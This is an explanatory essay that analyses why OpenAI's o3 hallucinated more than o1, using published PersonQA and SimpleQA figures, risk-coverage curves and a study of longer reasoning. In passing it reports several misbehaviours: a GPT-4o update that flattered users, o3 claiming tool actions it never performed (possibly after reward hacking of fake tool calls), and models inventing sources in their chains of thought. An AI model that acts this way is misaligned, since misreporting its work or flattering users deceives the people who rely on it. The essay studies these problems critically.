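# Do reasoning models hallucinate more because they make more claims?

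## What OpenAI reported about o3

Large language models sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact, which researchers call hallucinating. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model called o3 and reported at the same time that it hallucinated about twice as often as its predecessor, o1, on an in-house test of facts about people, although it also gave more correct answers. OpenAI's one-sentence explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more true ones and more false ones.

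o3 may have hallucinated more because it made more claims. If that fully explains the increase, o3 was about as reliable as o1 when it gave a definite answer, but gave one more often. If it explains only part of the increase, something in the way OpenAI built o3 also made its individual answers worse, which would be a different and more troubling defect. OpenAI has since taken o3 out of production, and the *GPT-5 System Card* lists another reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as its successor.

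### How a reasoning model differs from an ordinary chatbot

Every language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI pointed out in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that this text has no labels for true and false. A large model can learn spelling because it follows regular patterns, but a pet's birthday follows none, so a model that has not memorised the date can only guess or decline to answer.

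Developers then train the model further on how to behave. In preference tuning, people compare answers, and developers train the model to give answers like the ones people prefer. A second model often stands in for the human raters. OpenAI used this method to train GPT-4o, its general-purpose chat model at the time. People sometimes prefer false answers. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse nearly anything, including one user's belief that they were a god and a prophet. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days.

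Developers train a reasoning model in a further stage, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach it to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Much of this training is outcome-based, meaning it rewards the model when the final answer is correct, whatever steps led there. That suits mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer.

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the safety document released with the models, describes o3's training only in general terms. The models learned to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes through large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives slightly more detail about the training of a web-research tool that runs on an early version of o3. A grading model compared each response with a known correct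 answer or, on open-ended tasks, with a rubric. Neither card specifies what reward a response of "I don't know" received.

In its *GPT-4.5 System Card*, which covers a large model without reasoning training, OpenAI credited chain-of-thought reasoning with progress on hard scientific and logical problems, and larger-scale pretraining with fewer hallucinations. A reasoning model that misremembers facts is therefore consistent with what OpenAI had claimed about reasoning. Surprisingly, though, o3 hallucinated more than an earlier OpenAI reasoning model.

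### Two tests of factual recall

When a factual question has a single right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain, meaning that it gives no definite answer. On most tests, a model that abstains can expect a lower score than one that guesses. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday. A guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" is certain to score zero. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will score higher on a test that counts only correct answers, but it will also make many errors that the score does not reflect.

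SimpleQA, one of the two tests in the o3 card, records all three results. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, which was built at OpenAI and has 4,326 short questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. One human annotator wrote each question and its answer, with a link to the evidence. A second annotator answered it without seeing the first answer, and the question was kept only if the two answers matched. A third annotator then answered a sample of 1,000 questions, and from the results Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty.

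SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard. While writing them, annotators looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and discarded any question for which all four answers were correct. Error rates on SimpleQA are useful for comparing models, but because of this selection they don't show how often a model errs in everyday use.

A ChatGPT model grades each response by comparing it with the reference answer. For example, when the question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and a suggestion that the user look it up online counts as not attempted.

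Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. In results from Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o left 1.0% of questions unattempted, o1-preview (an early release of o1) left 9.2%, and Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, left 75.3%. Differences in knowledge do not explain this spread. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini, answered almost the same share correctly (8.6% and 8.1%), but GPT-4o-mini declined 0.9% of the questions while o1-mini, the reasoning model, declined 28.5%. In late 2024, then, OpenAI's reasoning models declined more often than its other models, so o3's greater readiness to answer compared with o1 does not look like an automatic effect of reasoning training.

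Much less is public about PersonQA, the test behind the headlines. It is an internal OpenAI dataset of questions and publicly available facts about people, and OpenAI has said the facts fall into 18 categories. The o3 card does not give the number of questions, sample questions or the grading instructions.

PersonQA has a known flaw that can penalize a model for making more claims. OpenAI found that the test overstated the hallucination rate of its deep research tool because parts of the answer key were out of date. If asked about a well-known person's children, the tool might correctly name more of them than the key listed, and the grader would mark the extra names as hallucinations. Deep research is an extreme case because it can search the web, but any model that gives more facts than the key contains runs the same risk. OpenAI did not say in the o3 system card whether it had fixed the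 key.

### The figures and OpenAI's account of them

The card reports each model's accuracy and hallucination rate on each test. Accuracy measures whether the model answered the question correctly, and the hallucination rate is, in OpenAI's words, "how often the model hallucinated".

| Test | Measure | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
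| PersonQA | Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| SimpleQA | Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

OpenAI expected o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside o3, to do worst on these tests because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It wrote that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which increases the number of both accurate and inaccurate claims. It called this effect minor on SimpleQA and more pronounced on PersonQA, and said that understanding the cause would take more research.

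OpenAI appears to have added the SimpleQA comparison later. When the software developer Simon Willison (2025) copied the section onto his blog on 21 April 2025, five days after the release, it covered only PersonQA and did not mention a minor effect. It already included the "more claims" sentence, so OpenAI first offered that explanation for a single test. The second test, SimpleQA, showed much less of the effect.

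OpenAI warned in the card that its figures for models already in service came from their latest versions and might differ from those it gave at launch. The PersonQA figures for o1 did change. A newsletter article on an earlier release, *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, gives o1 an accuracy of 0.55 and a hallucination rate of 0.20, while the o3 card gives 0.47 and 0.16. Both would fall if o1 had become more cautious about questions on people, so part of the gap between o1 and o3 may come from a change in o1. The SimpleQA figures are the same in the card as in OpenAI's earlier *Introducing GPT-4.5*, with 47% accuracy and a 44% hallucination rate for o1. Either o1 behaved the same on that test, or OpenAI reused the older figures.

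OpenAI's explanation for o4-mini is incomplete, because a small model's lack of knowledge explains why it gives fewer right answers but not why it gives wrong ones instead of abstaining. Five months later, OpenAI itself wrote that a small model can find it easier to know its limits, since a model with no knowledge of Māori can abstain, while one with a little has to estimate its confidence. The same post reported that o4-mini got 24% of SimpleQA questions right, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, slightly different from the card's figures. By comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and abstained on 52%.

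The sentence about o3 describes a pattern but does not explain its cause. If both rates in the table are shares of all the questions asked, a model whose correct and incorrect answers both increase must have answered more questions, so "more claims" only restates the table. It is not known why o3 answered more questions. Its training may have rewarded guessing. It may also have become less inclined to refuse questions about people, since OpenAI trains its models to turn down requests for private information and some of o1's abstentions on PersonQA could have been such refusals. The sentence also does not show whether the additional answers were less accurate than the rest.

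Even that supposition is uncertain, because OpenAI doesn't state in the card what it divided by to get the hallucination rate. It describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, yet defines accuracy as whether the model answered the question correctly. If the hallucination rate is a share of attempted answers only, the rise from 0.16 to 0.33 would mean that o3's attempts were less reliable than o1's, and more attempts could not by themselves explain that.

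### First reactions

Most of the press took the PersonQA figures at face value. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* credits TechCrunch with the first report and puts o3 at about twice o1's rate, with o4-mini wrong "almost half the time". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s leading models keep making things up* says that o3 hallucinated in response to 33% of questions, though OpenAI had not specified what the percentage was of. Willison found the change interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines, because it rested on an internal benchmark about which, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details.

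A version of OpenAI's explanation soon appeared in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), where Tim Sanders, a vice president at the software marketplace G2, disputed a New York Times article suggesting that hallucination gets worse as models get smarter. He said a reasoning model guesses repeatedly until it reaches a satisfactory answer, so it will hallucinate more because it will "take more swings at the plate". This argument conflates guesses in the chain of thought with claims in the final answer. Guesses that a model discards in its chain of thought do not count in SimpleQA, where the grader compares only the predicted answer with the reference. Making more guesses before answering could just as well lead to fewer errors in the final answer, if the model is any good at telling its better guesses from its worse ones.

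In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on training methods, attributed o3's oddities to over-optimisation, which happens when training is powerful enough to exploit flaws in the reward. His main example was a finding by the research group Transluce that o3 reported actions it had never carried out. Lambert suggested that training may have rewarded successful use of tools such as web search, and that the checking software sometimes accepted a fake tool call as real. After a few such rewards, the model would keep faking them. He also thought OpenAI might have used language models as judges on a large scale, and these are easier to fool than a program that checks a sum. Lambert offered all of this as conjecture, and inventing actions is quite different from getting facts about people wrong. But unlike OpenAI's account, his implies that more careful training would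 have prevented some of o3's false statements, however many statements it made in total.

### What "more claims" could mean

OpenAI did not define a claim, and "more claims" could refer to three quantities. Given the two tests, it most naturally means the number of questions answered. In this sense, a model that replies "I don't know" less often makes more claims, even if every answer is a single name.

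"More claims" could also refer to the number of claims in each answer. Asked for a short biography, one model might make three checkable claims and another thirty. If both had the same error rate, the longer biography would contain ten times as many false claims. SimpleQA cannot detect this, because Wei and colleagues restricted it to questions with one short answer to avoid responses with "dozens of factual claims". They left open whether a model that does well on short answers also does well on long ones. PersonQA might detect some of this effect if its questions invite lists, as the one about a person's children does.

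The phrase could instead refer to how often a model states flatly what it might have hedged. Public complaints are often about this, as in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it. SimpleQA grades, however, don't depend on tone. An answer that contradicts the reference counts as incorrect even if the model adds that it is not sure, so a model that dropped all its hedges and otherwise gave the same answers would get the same score.

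## Separating how often a model answers from how often it is wrong

On a test with one right answer per question, a model can raise its number of wrong answers by attempting more questions or by failing on more of those it attempts. A short equation connects the two:

wrong share = attempt rate × error rate per attempt

The wrong share is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions asked. The attempt rate is the share of questions to which the model gives a definite answer, right or wrong, and the error rate per attempt is wrong answers divided by questions attempted. The wrong share equals the attempt rate times the error rate per attempt. This is true by definition, because the number of attempts cancels out. The equation can therefore show whether two models differ in attempt rate, error rate per attempt, or both, but it cannot be evidence for any explanation of the difference.

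In Wei and colleagues' tests on SimpleQA, GPT-4o-mini got 90.5% of all the questions wrong and o1-mini got 63.4% wrong. Nearly all of this 27-point gap comes from o1-mini declining more questions. GPT-4o-mini attempted 99.1% of the questions, while o1-mini attempted 71.5%. When they did answer, they were wrong about equally often (91% and 89% of the time).

The comparison between o1 and o3 is not so clean, because both quantities changed.

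### Dividing the rise between the two causes

Suppose that both PersonQA figures in OpenAI's o3 system card, accuracy and hallucination rate, are shares of all the questions asked. Then o1 was right on 47% and wrong on 16%, so it attempted 63%. o3 was right on 59% and wrong on 33%, so it attempted 92%, including most of the questions o1 left unanswered. o3 was also wrong more often when it did answer, on 36% of its attempts compared with 25% for o1.

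The share of questions a model gets wrong is its attempt rate multiplied by its error rate per attempt, and both rates rose from o1 to o3. The rise in attempts alone would have added 7.4 percentage points of wrong answers (29 points more attempts, at o1's error rate of 25%). The rise in the error rate alone would have added 6.6 points (o1's attempts on 63% of questions, at an error rate about 10.5 points higher). The remaining 3.0 points come from applying the increase in the error rate to the additional attempts, so they exist only because both rates rose.

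The corner is the part of the increase that depends on both changes, and there is no purely arithmetical reason to assign it to one rather than the other. Splitting it equally attributes 8.9 of the 17 points to more attempts and 8.1 to more errors per attempt, which is the same as weighting each change by the average of the two models. Applying o3's error rate to the extra attempts would assign the whole corner to more attempts, while applying o1's would assign none of it to them.

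| Comparison of o3 with o1 | Rise in wrong share (points) | From more attempts | From more errors per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, average of both models as weights | 17 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| PersonQA, extra attempts at o1's error rate | 17 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| PersonQA, extra attempts at o3's error rate | 17 | 10.4 | 6.6 |
| PersonQA, average weights, o1's February 2025 figures | 13 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
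| SimpleQA, average of both models as weights | 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

More attempts therefore account for somewhere between 43% and 61% of the PersonQA rise, depending on a choice that has no right answer.

The result also depends on which o1 figures are used. On the same reading, the February figures that OpenAI (2025) published for o1, 55% right and 20% hallucinated, mean that it attempted 75% of the questions and got 27% of those wrong. Compared with that version of o1, more attempts explain well under half of the rise. Between February and April, o1's published attempt rate fell by 12 points while its error rate per attempt barely changed, and correct answers made up two-thirds of the net drop. If the model did change, it seems more to have become reluctant to discuss people than to have become better at spotting its own mistakes. However, OpenAI may have changed the grading instead, and rounding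 makes these small differences imprecise.

On SimpleQA, o1 attempted 91% of the questions and o3 attempted nearly all of them, while the error rate per attempt rose from about 48% to 51%. OpenAI called the "more claims" effect minor on this test. The attempt rates suggest this is because o1 had left only 9% of the questions unanswered, compared with 37% on PersonQA, so o3 had little room to answer more. Because the published figures are rounded, the increase in errors per attempt on SimpleQA could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 3.7 points.

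### What o3's extra answers were worth

On PersonQA, o3 attempted 29 percentage points more of the questions than o1, with 12 points more right answers and 17 points more wrong ones. If o3 matched o1's results on every question o1 answered, about 41% of its additional answers were right, compared with 75% of o1's answers.

On SimpleQA, attempts rose by 9 percentage points, correct answers by 2 and wrong answers by 7, so about 22% of the additional answers were correct, compared with 52% of o1's. The 22% could easily be 10 points too high or too low, because it is calculated from small differences between rounded figures.

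A user could reasonably disagree with OpenAI about whether this was a good trade. Someone who checks every answer gains from suggestions that are right 41% of the time, but someone who relies on the answers without checking them gets more false answers than true ones from the change. How much worse a wrong answer is than no answer depends on the use, and anyone designing a scoring rule that penalises wrong answers has to choose a number for it.

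The published totals cannot test the strong assumption that o3 kept o1's results. o1 answered 63% of the questions, with 47 points right and 16 wrong. Suppose that o3 had become less reliable on those questions, with 42 points right and 21 wrong. If 17 of its 29 points of new answers (59%) were right and 12 wrong, its totals would be the 59% right and 33% wrong that OpenAI reported. Or suppose that o3 had become more reliable and got 50 of the 63 points right. The totals would still match if only 9 of the 29 points of new answers (31%) were right. o3 may also have declined some questions that o1 answered, which would complicate the calculation.

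Results for each question would settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published them. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) made a similar comparison in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, though their 14 models did not include o1 or o3. They gave a model the same question at two levels of reasoning effort. When only one response was wrong, they checked whether the other was correct or an abstention. The same check on o1 and o3 would show how many of o3's errors were on questions o1 declined and how many were on questions o1 answered correctly.

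### What OpenAI divided by

All of these figures depend on reading the hallucination rate as a share of all questions, but it may be a share of attempts only. Accuracy must be a share of all questions. Every attempt is either right or wrong, so if OpenAI had divided both rates by attempts, they would add up to 100%, but o1's PersonQA figures add up to 63%.

If the hallucination rate is a share of attempts, then o1 was right on 84% of its attempts. It answered 47% of all questions correctly, so it must have attempted 47/84 of them, or 56%. By the same reasoning, o3 attempted 59/67, or 88%. From o1 to o3, the error rate per attempt doubles from 16% to 33%, and the share of all questions answered wrongly rises from 9% to 29%. If we split this 20-point rise using the average of the two models' rates, about 8 points come from more attempts and about 12 from more errors per attempt. Less reliable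 answers would then account for most of the rise, but if we apply o3's error rate to the extra attempts, those attempts account for slightly more than half.

A model's published accuracy and hallucination rate are not enough to tell whether the hallucination rate is a share of attempts or of all questions. If it is a share of attempts, accuracy equals the attempt rate multiplied by one minus the hallucination rate. The attempt rate cannot exceed 100%, so the two figures add up to at most 100%. The same limit applies if both are shares of all questions.

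OpenAI's definitions help only a little more. OpenAI used the same vague wording in the GPT-4.5 card, the later o3 card and its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page where it updated test results between releases. Its clearest definition is in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. That card defines accuracy as "did the model answer the question correctly" and hallucination rate as "did the model answer the question incorrectly". The natural way to turn these into rates is to divide the number of correct answers and the number of incorrect answers by the same number of questions.

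SimpleQA allows a better check because OpenAI once published the abstention rate too. In a blog post, OpenAI reported that o4-mini got 24% of the questions right, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, and it explicitly equated the error rate with the hallucination rate. The gpt-oss card gives almost the same figures for o4-mini, with an accuracy of 23.4% and a hallucination rate of 75.0%. If that 75.0% were a share of attempts, o4-mini would have abstained on about 6% of the questions, not 1%. The o1 figures also suggest that the rates are shares of all questions. On that reading, o1 left 9% of SimpleQA unanswered, close to the 9.2% that Wei and colleagues measured for o1-preview, whereas shares of attempts would imply 16%.

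So on SimpleQA, OpenAI almost certainly divided by all questions. It probably did the same for PersonQA, which appears in the same table under the same heading. But a change in o4-mini's PersonQA results casts some doubt on this. In April 2025, OpenAI gave o4-mini an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%. In the gpt-oss card four months later, the accuracy was still 36%, but the hallucination rate had dropped to 36%. OpenAI gave no reason for the drop alongside the new figures. It may have updated the model or changed how the grader treats evasive replies. Switching the denominator from attempts to all questions would also account for most of the drop, since 48% of o4-mini's attempts would be about 33% of all questions, close to the new figure. OpenAI also reworded its definition between the two cards.

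Adding accuracy to the hallucination rate gives the attempt rate only if each response receives a single grade, which is also uncertain for PersonQA. Some of its questions seem to have lists as answers, and a partly correct list might count as accurate, as hallucinated, or as both. If PersonQA allows a response to receive both grades, o3 attempted fewer than 92% of the questions. OpenAI did publish its rule for another test of facts about people: one wrong detail makes the entire response a hallucination (OpenAI, 2025, *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*).

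The hallucination rate is probably a share of all questions, and the calculations below treat it that way. The drop in o4-mini's figure is a good reason to remain uncertain.

### How answering more questions raises the error rate

The error rate per attempt depends partly on which questions a model attempts, so the two parts of the 17-point rise don't separate a harmless effect of o3's greater tendency to answer (8.9 points) from a harmful effect of its answers becoming less reliable (8.1 points).

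Suppose a model would answer 80% of 50 easier questions correctly and 30% of 50 harder ones. If it answers only the easier questions, it gives 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so 20% of its attempts are errors. If it answers all 100, it gives 55 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so 45% of its attempts are errors. The error rate per attempt more than doubles, even though the model's knowledge and its answer to any given question are unchanged. This is a selection effect, because the model looks more reliable per answer when it skips the questions it would most often get wrong.

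The rectangle method's split can be misleading. In this example, the wrong share rises by 35 points, from 10% to 45%, only because the model became more willing to answer. Yet with average weights, about 16 of those points are attributed to more attempts and about 19 to more errors per attempt. The 8.1 points in the comparison of o3 with o1 could in principle also come from a greater willingness to answer, or they could reflect answers that really did get worse, and the split cannot distinguish the two.

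The selection effect occurs only if a model tends to abstain on the questions it is more likely to get wrong. A model that abstained at random would have the same error rate per attempt however many questions it answered. If o1 had abstained at random on PersonQA, and o3 were the same model abstaining less often, o3 would have answered 92% of the questions at o1's error rate of 25% and been wrong on about 23% of all questions. The published figure is 33%, about 10 points higher, so the additional questions were harder than the ones o1 answered, or o3's answers were worse, or both.

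There is good evidence that models abstain selectively. Wei and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the confidence models stated. OpenAI's joint exercise with Anthropic, in which each company tested the other's models, shows a similar pattern across subjects. On SimpleQA without web access, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about a third of the history questions. On music questions, which were especially difficult for nearly all the models, Opus 4 declined 62% and Sonnet 4 declined 81%. The two models abstained on roughly the right questions, but their selection was far from perfect. Sonnet 4 correctly answered only a quarter of the music questions it attempted.

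OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, suggests how often a model's least reliable answers can be wrong. The newer model attempted 51 percentage points fewer of the SimpleQA questions. Its share of right answers fell by 2 points and its share of wrong answers by 49, so wrong answers made up about 96% of the net reduction. The newer model may also know different things. Still, o3's additional answers on PersonQA, 41% of them right by the same kind of estimate, look much better than blind guesses.

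### The risk-coverage curve

A single error rate doesn't show how selective a model was about which questions to answer, so researchers often prefer to plot a curve. They rank the model's answers from most to least confident, then calculate what the error rate per attempt would be if the model answered only its surest 10% of questions, its surest 20%, and so on up to all of them. The result is a risk-coverage curve, with coverage (the attempt rate) on the horizontal axis and risk (the error rate per attempt) on the vertical axis.

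For the model with 100 questions, the curve stays flat at 20% until the model has answered the 50 questions it is good at. Its answers to the other 50 are wrong 70% of the time. The curve rises gradually because it averages these answers with the earlier, better ones, and it reaches 45% when the model has answered everything.

Training can move a model along its curve on such a plot by making it more or less willing to answer. It can also shift the curve itself, which changes how many errors the model makes at the same attempt rate. A lower curve means fewer errors, either because the model knows more or because it has become better at choosing which questions to skip.

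Models with the same error rate per attempt may still differ in ability if one answers many more questions. On SimpleQA without web access, OpenAI reported that o3, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers, and so about the same error rate per attempt. But o3 answered nearly every question, while the Claude models declined a large share. o3 therefore looks much worse when measured by the share of all questions answered wrongly. If it can tell its better answers from its worse ones, though, it would probably have a lower error rate per attempt than the Claude models when declining as many questions, which would put its curve below theirs.

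### "More claims" as a testable hypothesis

OpenAI's remark about o3 can be restated as a testable hypothesis using the risk-coverage curve. The hypothesis is that o3 answers questions with less confidence than o1 required, but is wrong no more often than o1 at any given attempt rate. This would mean that o3 moved along o1's curve, or along a better one. The hypothesis is false if o3's curve lies above o1's, because o3 would then make more errors even when it answered no more questions.

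One way to test the hypothesis is to raise o1's attempt rate to o3's. A researcher could instruct o1 to give its best guess on PersonQA questions it would normally decline, starting with those it is surest of, until it had attempted 92% of the questions. Before the extra guesses, o1 answers 16% of all questions wrong, compared with 33% for o3. The guesses would cover another 29% of the questions, and o1 would match o3 if it got 41% of them right. If it got fewer right, o3 would be the more reliable model at that attempt rate, and the hypothesis would hold there. If it got more right, o3 would be the less reliable model, and making more claims would not fully explain the rise in wrong answers. On SimpleQA, o1 declined 9% of the questions and would need to get about 22% of those right to match o3.

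Neither threshold is implausible. o1 was right on 75% of the PersonQA questions it chose to answer, and it would probably do considerably worse on the questions it avoided. The two sets of o1 figures even fit a single curve reasonably well. Moving from the 63% of questions that the April version answered to the 75% that the February version answered adds answers that are about 67% right, and moving from there to o3's 92% adds answers that are about 24% right. A risk-coverage curve predicts that the added answers will get steadily worse as a model attempts more questions. But this comparison assumes that the two versions of o1 and the one version of o3 knew the same things, which is the point at issue, so it shows only that the hypothesis is compatible with OpenAI's figures.

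Privacy refusals could spoil the test, because o1 may have been able to answer correctly many of the questions it declined for that reason. Forcing it to answer would then produce many right answers and make o3 look worse by comparison. The published figures for o3 would also be harder to excuse, since it would have gotten 59% of relatively easy questions wrong. A fair test would have to rank the questions by o1's confidence and ignore its refusals.

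A researcher could also run the test in reverse by making o3 withhold its least certain answers until it attempted only 63% of PersonQA, then checking whether its error rate per attempt fell to 25% or below. The researcher could measure certainty by how often o3 repeats the same answer when asked a question many times. Wei and colleagues found that this frequency closely tracked accuracy for o1-preview. SimpleQA's questions are public, so anyone with access to both models could run either version of the test on it, but only OpenAI can run the test on PersonQA, where the rise was largest.

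## What longer thinking does to a model's willingness to answer

o3 and o1 came out of different training and may know different things, so comparing them cannot show what the thinking itself does. A cleaner experiment keeps the model fixed and changes only how long it thinks. Zhao and colleagues ran that experiment on 14 reasoning models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In most of them, longer thinking brought no steady gain in right answers. In several it brought many more wrong ones, mostly on questions that the same model had declined when it thought less.

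### One model at several lengths of thinking

The researchers used different methods to lengthen the thinking, depending on the model. OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok-3 mini have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. Google's Gemini 2.5 models and Claude Sonnet 4 accept a budget of thinking tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. For the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, the researchers added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking, up to 12 times in a row.

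All the tests were closed-book, so the models had no search tool or documents. Zhao and colleagues drew 800 questions from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which covers things people commonly look up. They also used all 824 questions in FRAMES, each of which requires several facts at once. An example is which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

The prompt told the model to answer "only when you are sure of it" and to say "I don't know" otherwise. GPT-4o-mini then graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers checked 300 of these grades and disagreed with only two. Their hallucination ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions, so it is the wrong share, which is uncertain for OpenAI's figures.

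GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions when they were allowed to say "I don't know", so the researchers removed that permission from their prompts. They also told Claude to use its whole thinking budget. These changes make it unfair to compare the two models with the other twelve, but each model's own results can still be compared with each other.

Longer thinking hardly changed accuracy. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three tests. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high. The Gemini 2.5 models improved by over 6 points on SimpleQA as their budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the smallest budgets had cut their thinking off halfway.

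The share of wrong answers changed much more. On SimpleQA, it rose by over 15 points for GPT-5 mini as the model's thinking grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300. It rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini (a small OpenAI reasoning model from before o3) and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse by more than 5 points on every test. On SimpleQA, the wrong share fell for two models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its own reasoning model.

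At low effort, GPT-5 mini got 22% of SimpleQA right and 41% wrong, so about 65% of its attempts were errors. If its accuracy stayed the same at high effort while the share it got wrong rose by 15 points, about 72% of its attempts would be errors, even though its stored knowledge had not changed. This increase would be a selection effect, because the extra questions it attempted were ones it was bad at.

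The wording of the prompt can matter more than the length of the thinking. When Zhao and colleagues tested four other models without telling them they could abstain, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA exceeded 70% for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 90% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. A model that already answers nearly every question has little room to become more willing to answer, which may be one reason studies with different prompts disagree about the effect of longer thinking.

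### Where the new wrong answers came from

Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%, so if accuracy stays level and the share of wrong answers rises, the share of abstentions must fall by the same amount. But accuracy could also stay level if the model lost some right answers by thinking longer and gained an equal number of new ones. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues compared the model's responses to the same question at two levels of effort.

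Each new hallucination at higher effort was compared with the grade for the lower-effort response to the same question. If that response was correct, longer thinking had replaced a right answer with a false one, and if it was an abstention, longer thinking had replaced "I don't know" with a false answer.

For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new hallucinations came from questions it had left unanswered at low effort. The share was over 85% on the other two tests. GPT-5 mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern.

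The 95% is a little less striking than it looks, because a new hallucination can only come from a question the model previously declined or got right, and a model that knows little has few right answers to lose. Suppose a model declined 70% of the questions and got 7% right. If new errors were spread randomly across those questions, 91% would be on ones it had declined. The 95% is therefore weak evidence that longer thinking preserves right answers. Combined with the steady accuracy, though, it makes it unlikely that many right answers became wrong while a similar number of others became right.

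Chance plays some part too, since a model can respond differently to the same question on two runs at the same effort. But random switches would go in both directions, so they could hardly produce a net rise of 25 points.

The models that improved did so mostly by answering fewer questions. When Grok-3 mini stopped hallucinating on a SimpleQA question at high effort, it abstained 93.1% of the time and answered correctly 6.9% of the time. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained in 88.8% of such cases. The only clear exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, where 71.5% of the responses that stopped being hallucinations became correct when the thinking budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens. FRAMES questions take several steps, and at the smaller budget the model had often answered before finishing them.

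More computation does not always make a model more willing to answer. Zhao and colleagues also used extra computation to ask a model the same question up to 15 times and take the majority answer. Hallucinations fell in all five models, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini. Accuracy mostly stayed flat, as before, and between 74% and 87% of the hallucinations that disappeared from GPT-5 mini and o3-mini became abstentions. Separate attempts can disagree with one another, which reveals that the model is guessing, whereas a single long chain of thought builds on whatever it already contains.

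### How a guess gathers support

The chains of thought of gpt-oss-20b suggest how an abstention turns into a false answer. One SimpleQA question is about the year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. The correct answer is 1993. At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014 in a few lines, wrote that it was uncertain and declined to answer.

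At high effort, the model tried 2008 and 2004, then wrote that the award came "maybe in 2005". To support 2005, it wrote that his CV might list that year, then that it remembered the society's web page, and finally it quoted an entry from that page. It made up this evidence and had no way to look anything up. Early on, it had also written that the fellowships began in 2001, which would have ruled out the correct year. Several times it wrote that it should answer only if sure, and each time it invented another memory to justify an answer.

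Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when asked the amount of a bail bond from 2006. With 256 tokens, its thinking stopped before it reached a figure, and it declined to answer. With 512, it described finding the same figure, $2 million, in CNN, The New York Times and court summaries, again without access to any of them. The bond was $3,000. The model had declined earlier because it ran out of tokens, not because it showed better judgement. So for the models with small token budgets, some of the apparent growth in willingness to answer comes only from letting them finish thinking that the researchers had cut short.

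Zhao and colleagues call the pattern confirmation bias, and they also looked for quantitative evidence of it. When gpt-oss-20b answered SimpleQA questions incorrectly, its final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the chain of thought at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, this fell from 68.2% to 26.3%. The wrong answer also recurred more often in the longer chains.

These positions are easy to misread because they are fractions of chains that differ greatly in length. On SimpleQA, the high-effort chains were on average more than eight times as long. If that also holds for the chains that ended in a wrong answer, 17% of a long chain is about three times as many tokens as 46% of a short one. In that case, the model did not settle on its guess any sooner at high effort, but it reasoned for far longer afterwards. The extra reasoning leaves more room for inventing support,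 but doesn't prove that the invented support caused the answer.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a causal link. It found that when a model invents intermediate facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be a hallucination. Favouring chains of thought without hallucinated facts also raised accuracy. Both results fit the Mylopoulos example, where each false memory became a premise for the next.

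### What thinking cannot add

A mathematical argument explains why accuracy might stay flat. Zhao and colleagues start from facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, and treat thinking as a process that can only rework what the trained model already contains. If A is the correct answer, M the trained model and R its final response, then

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

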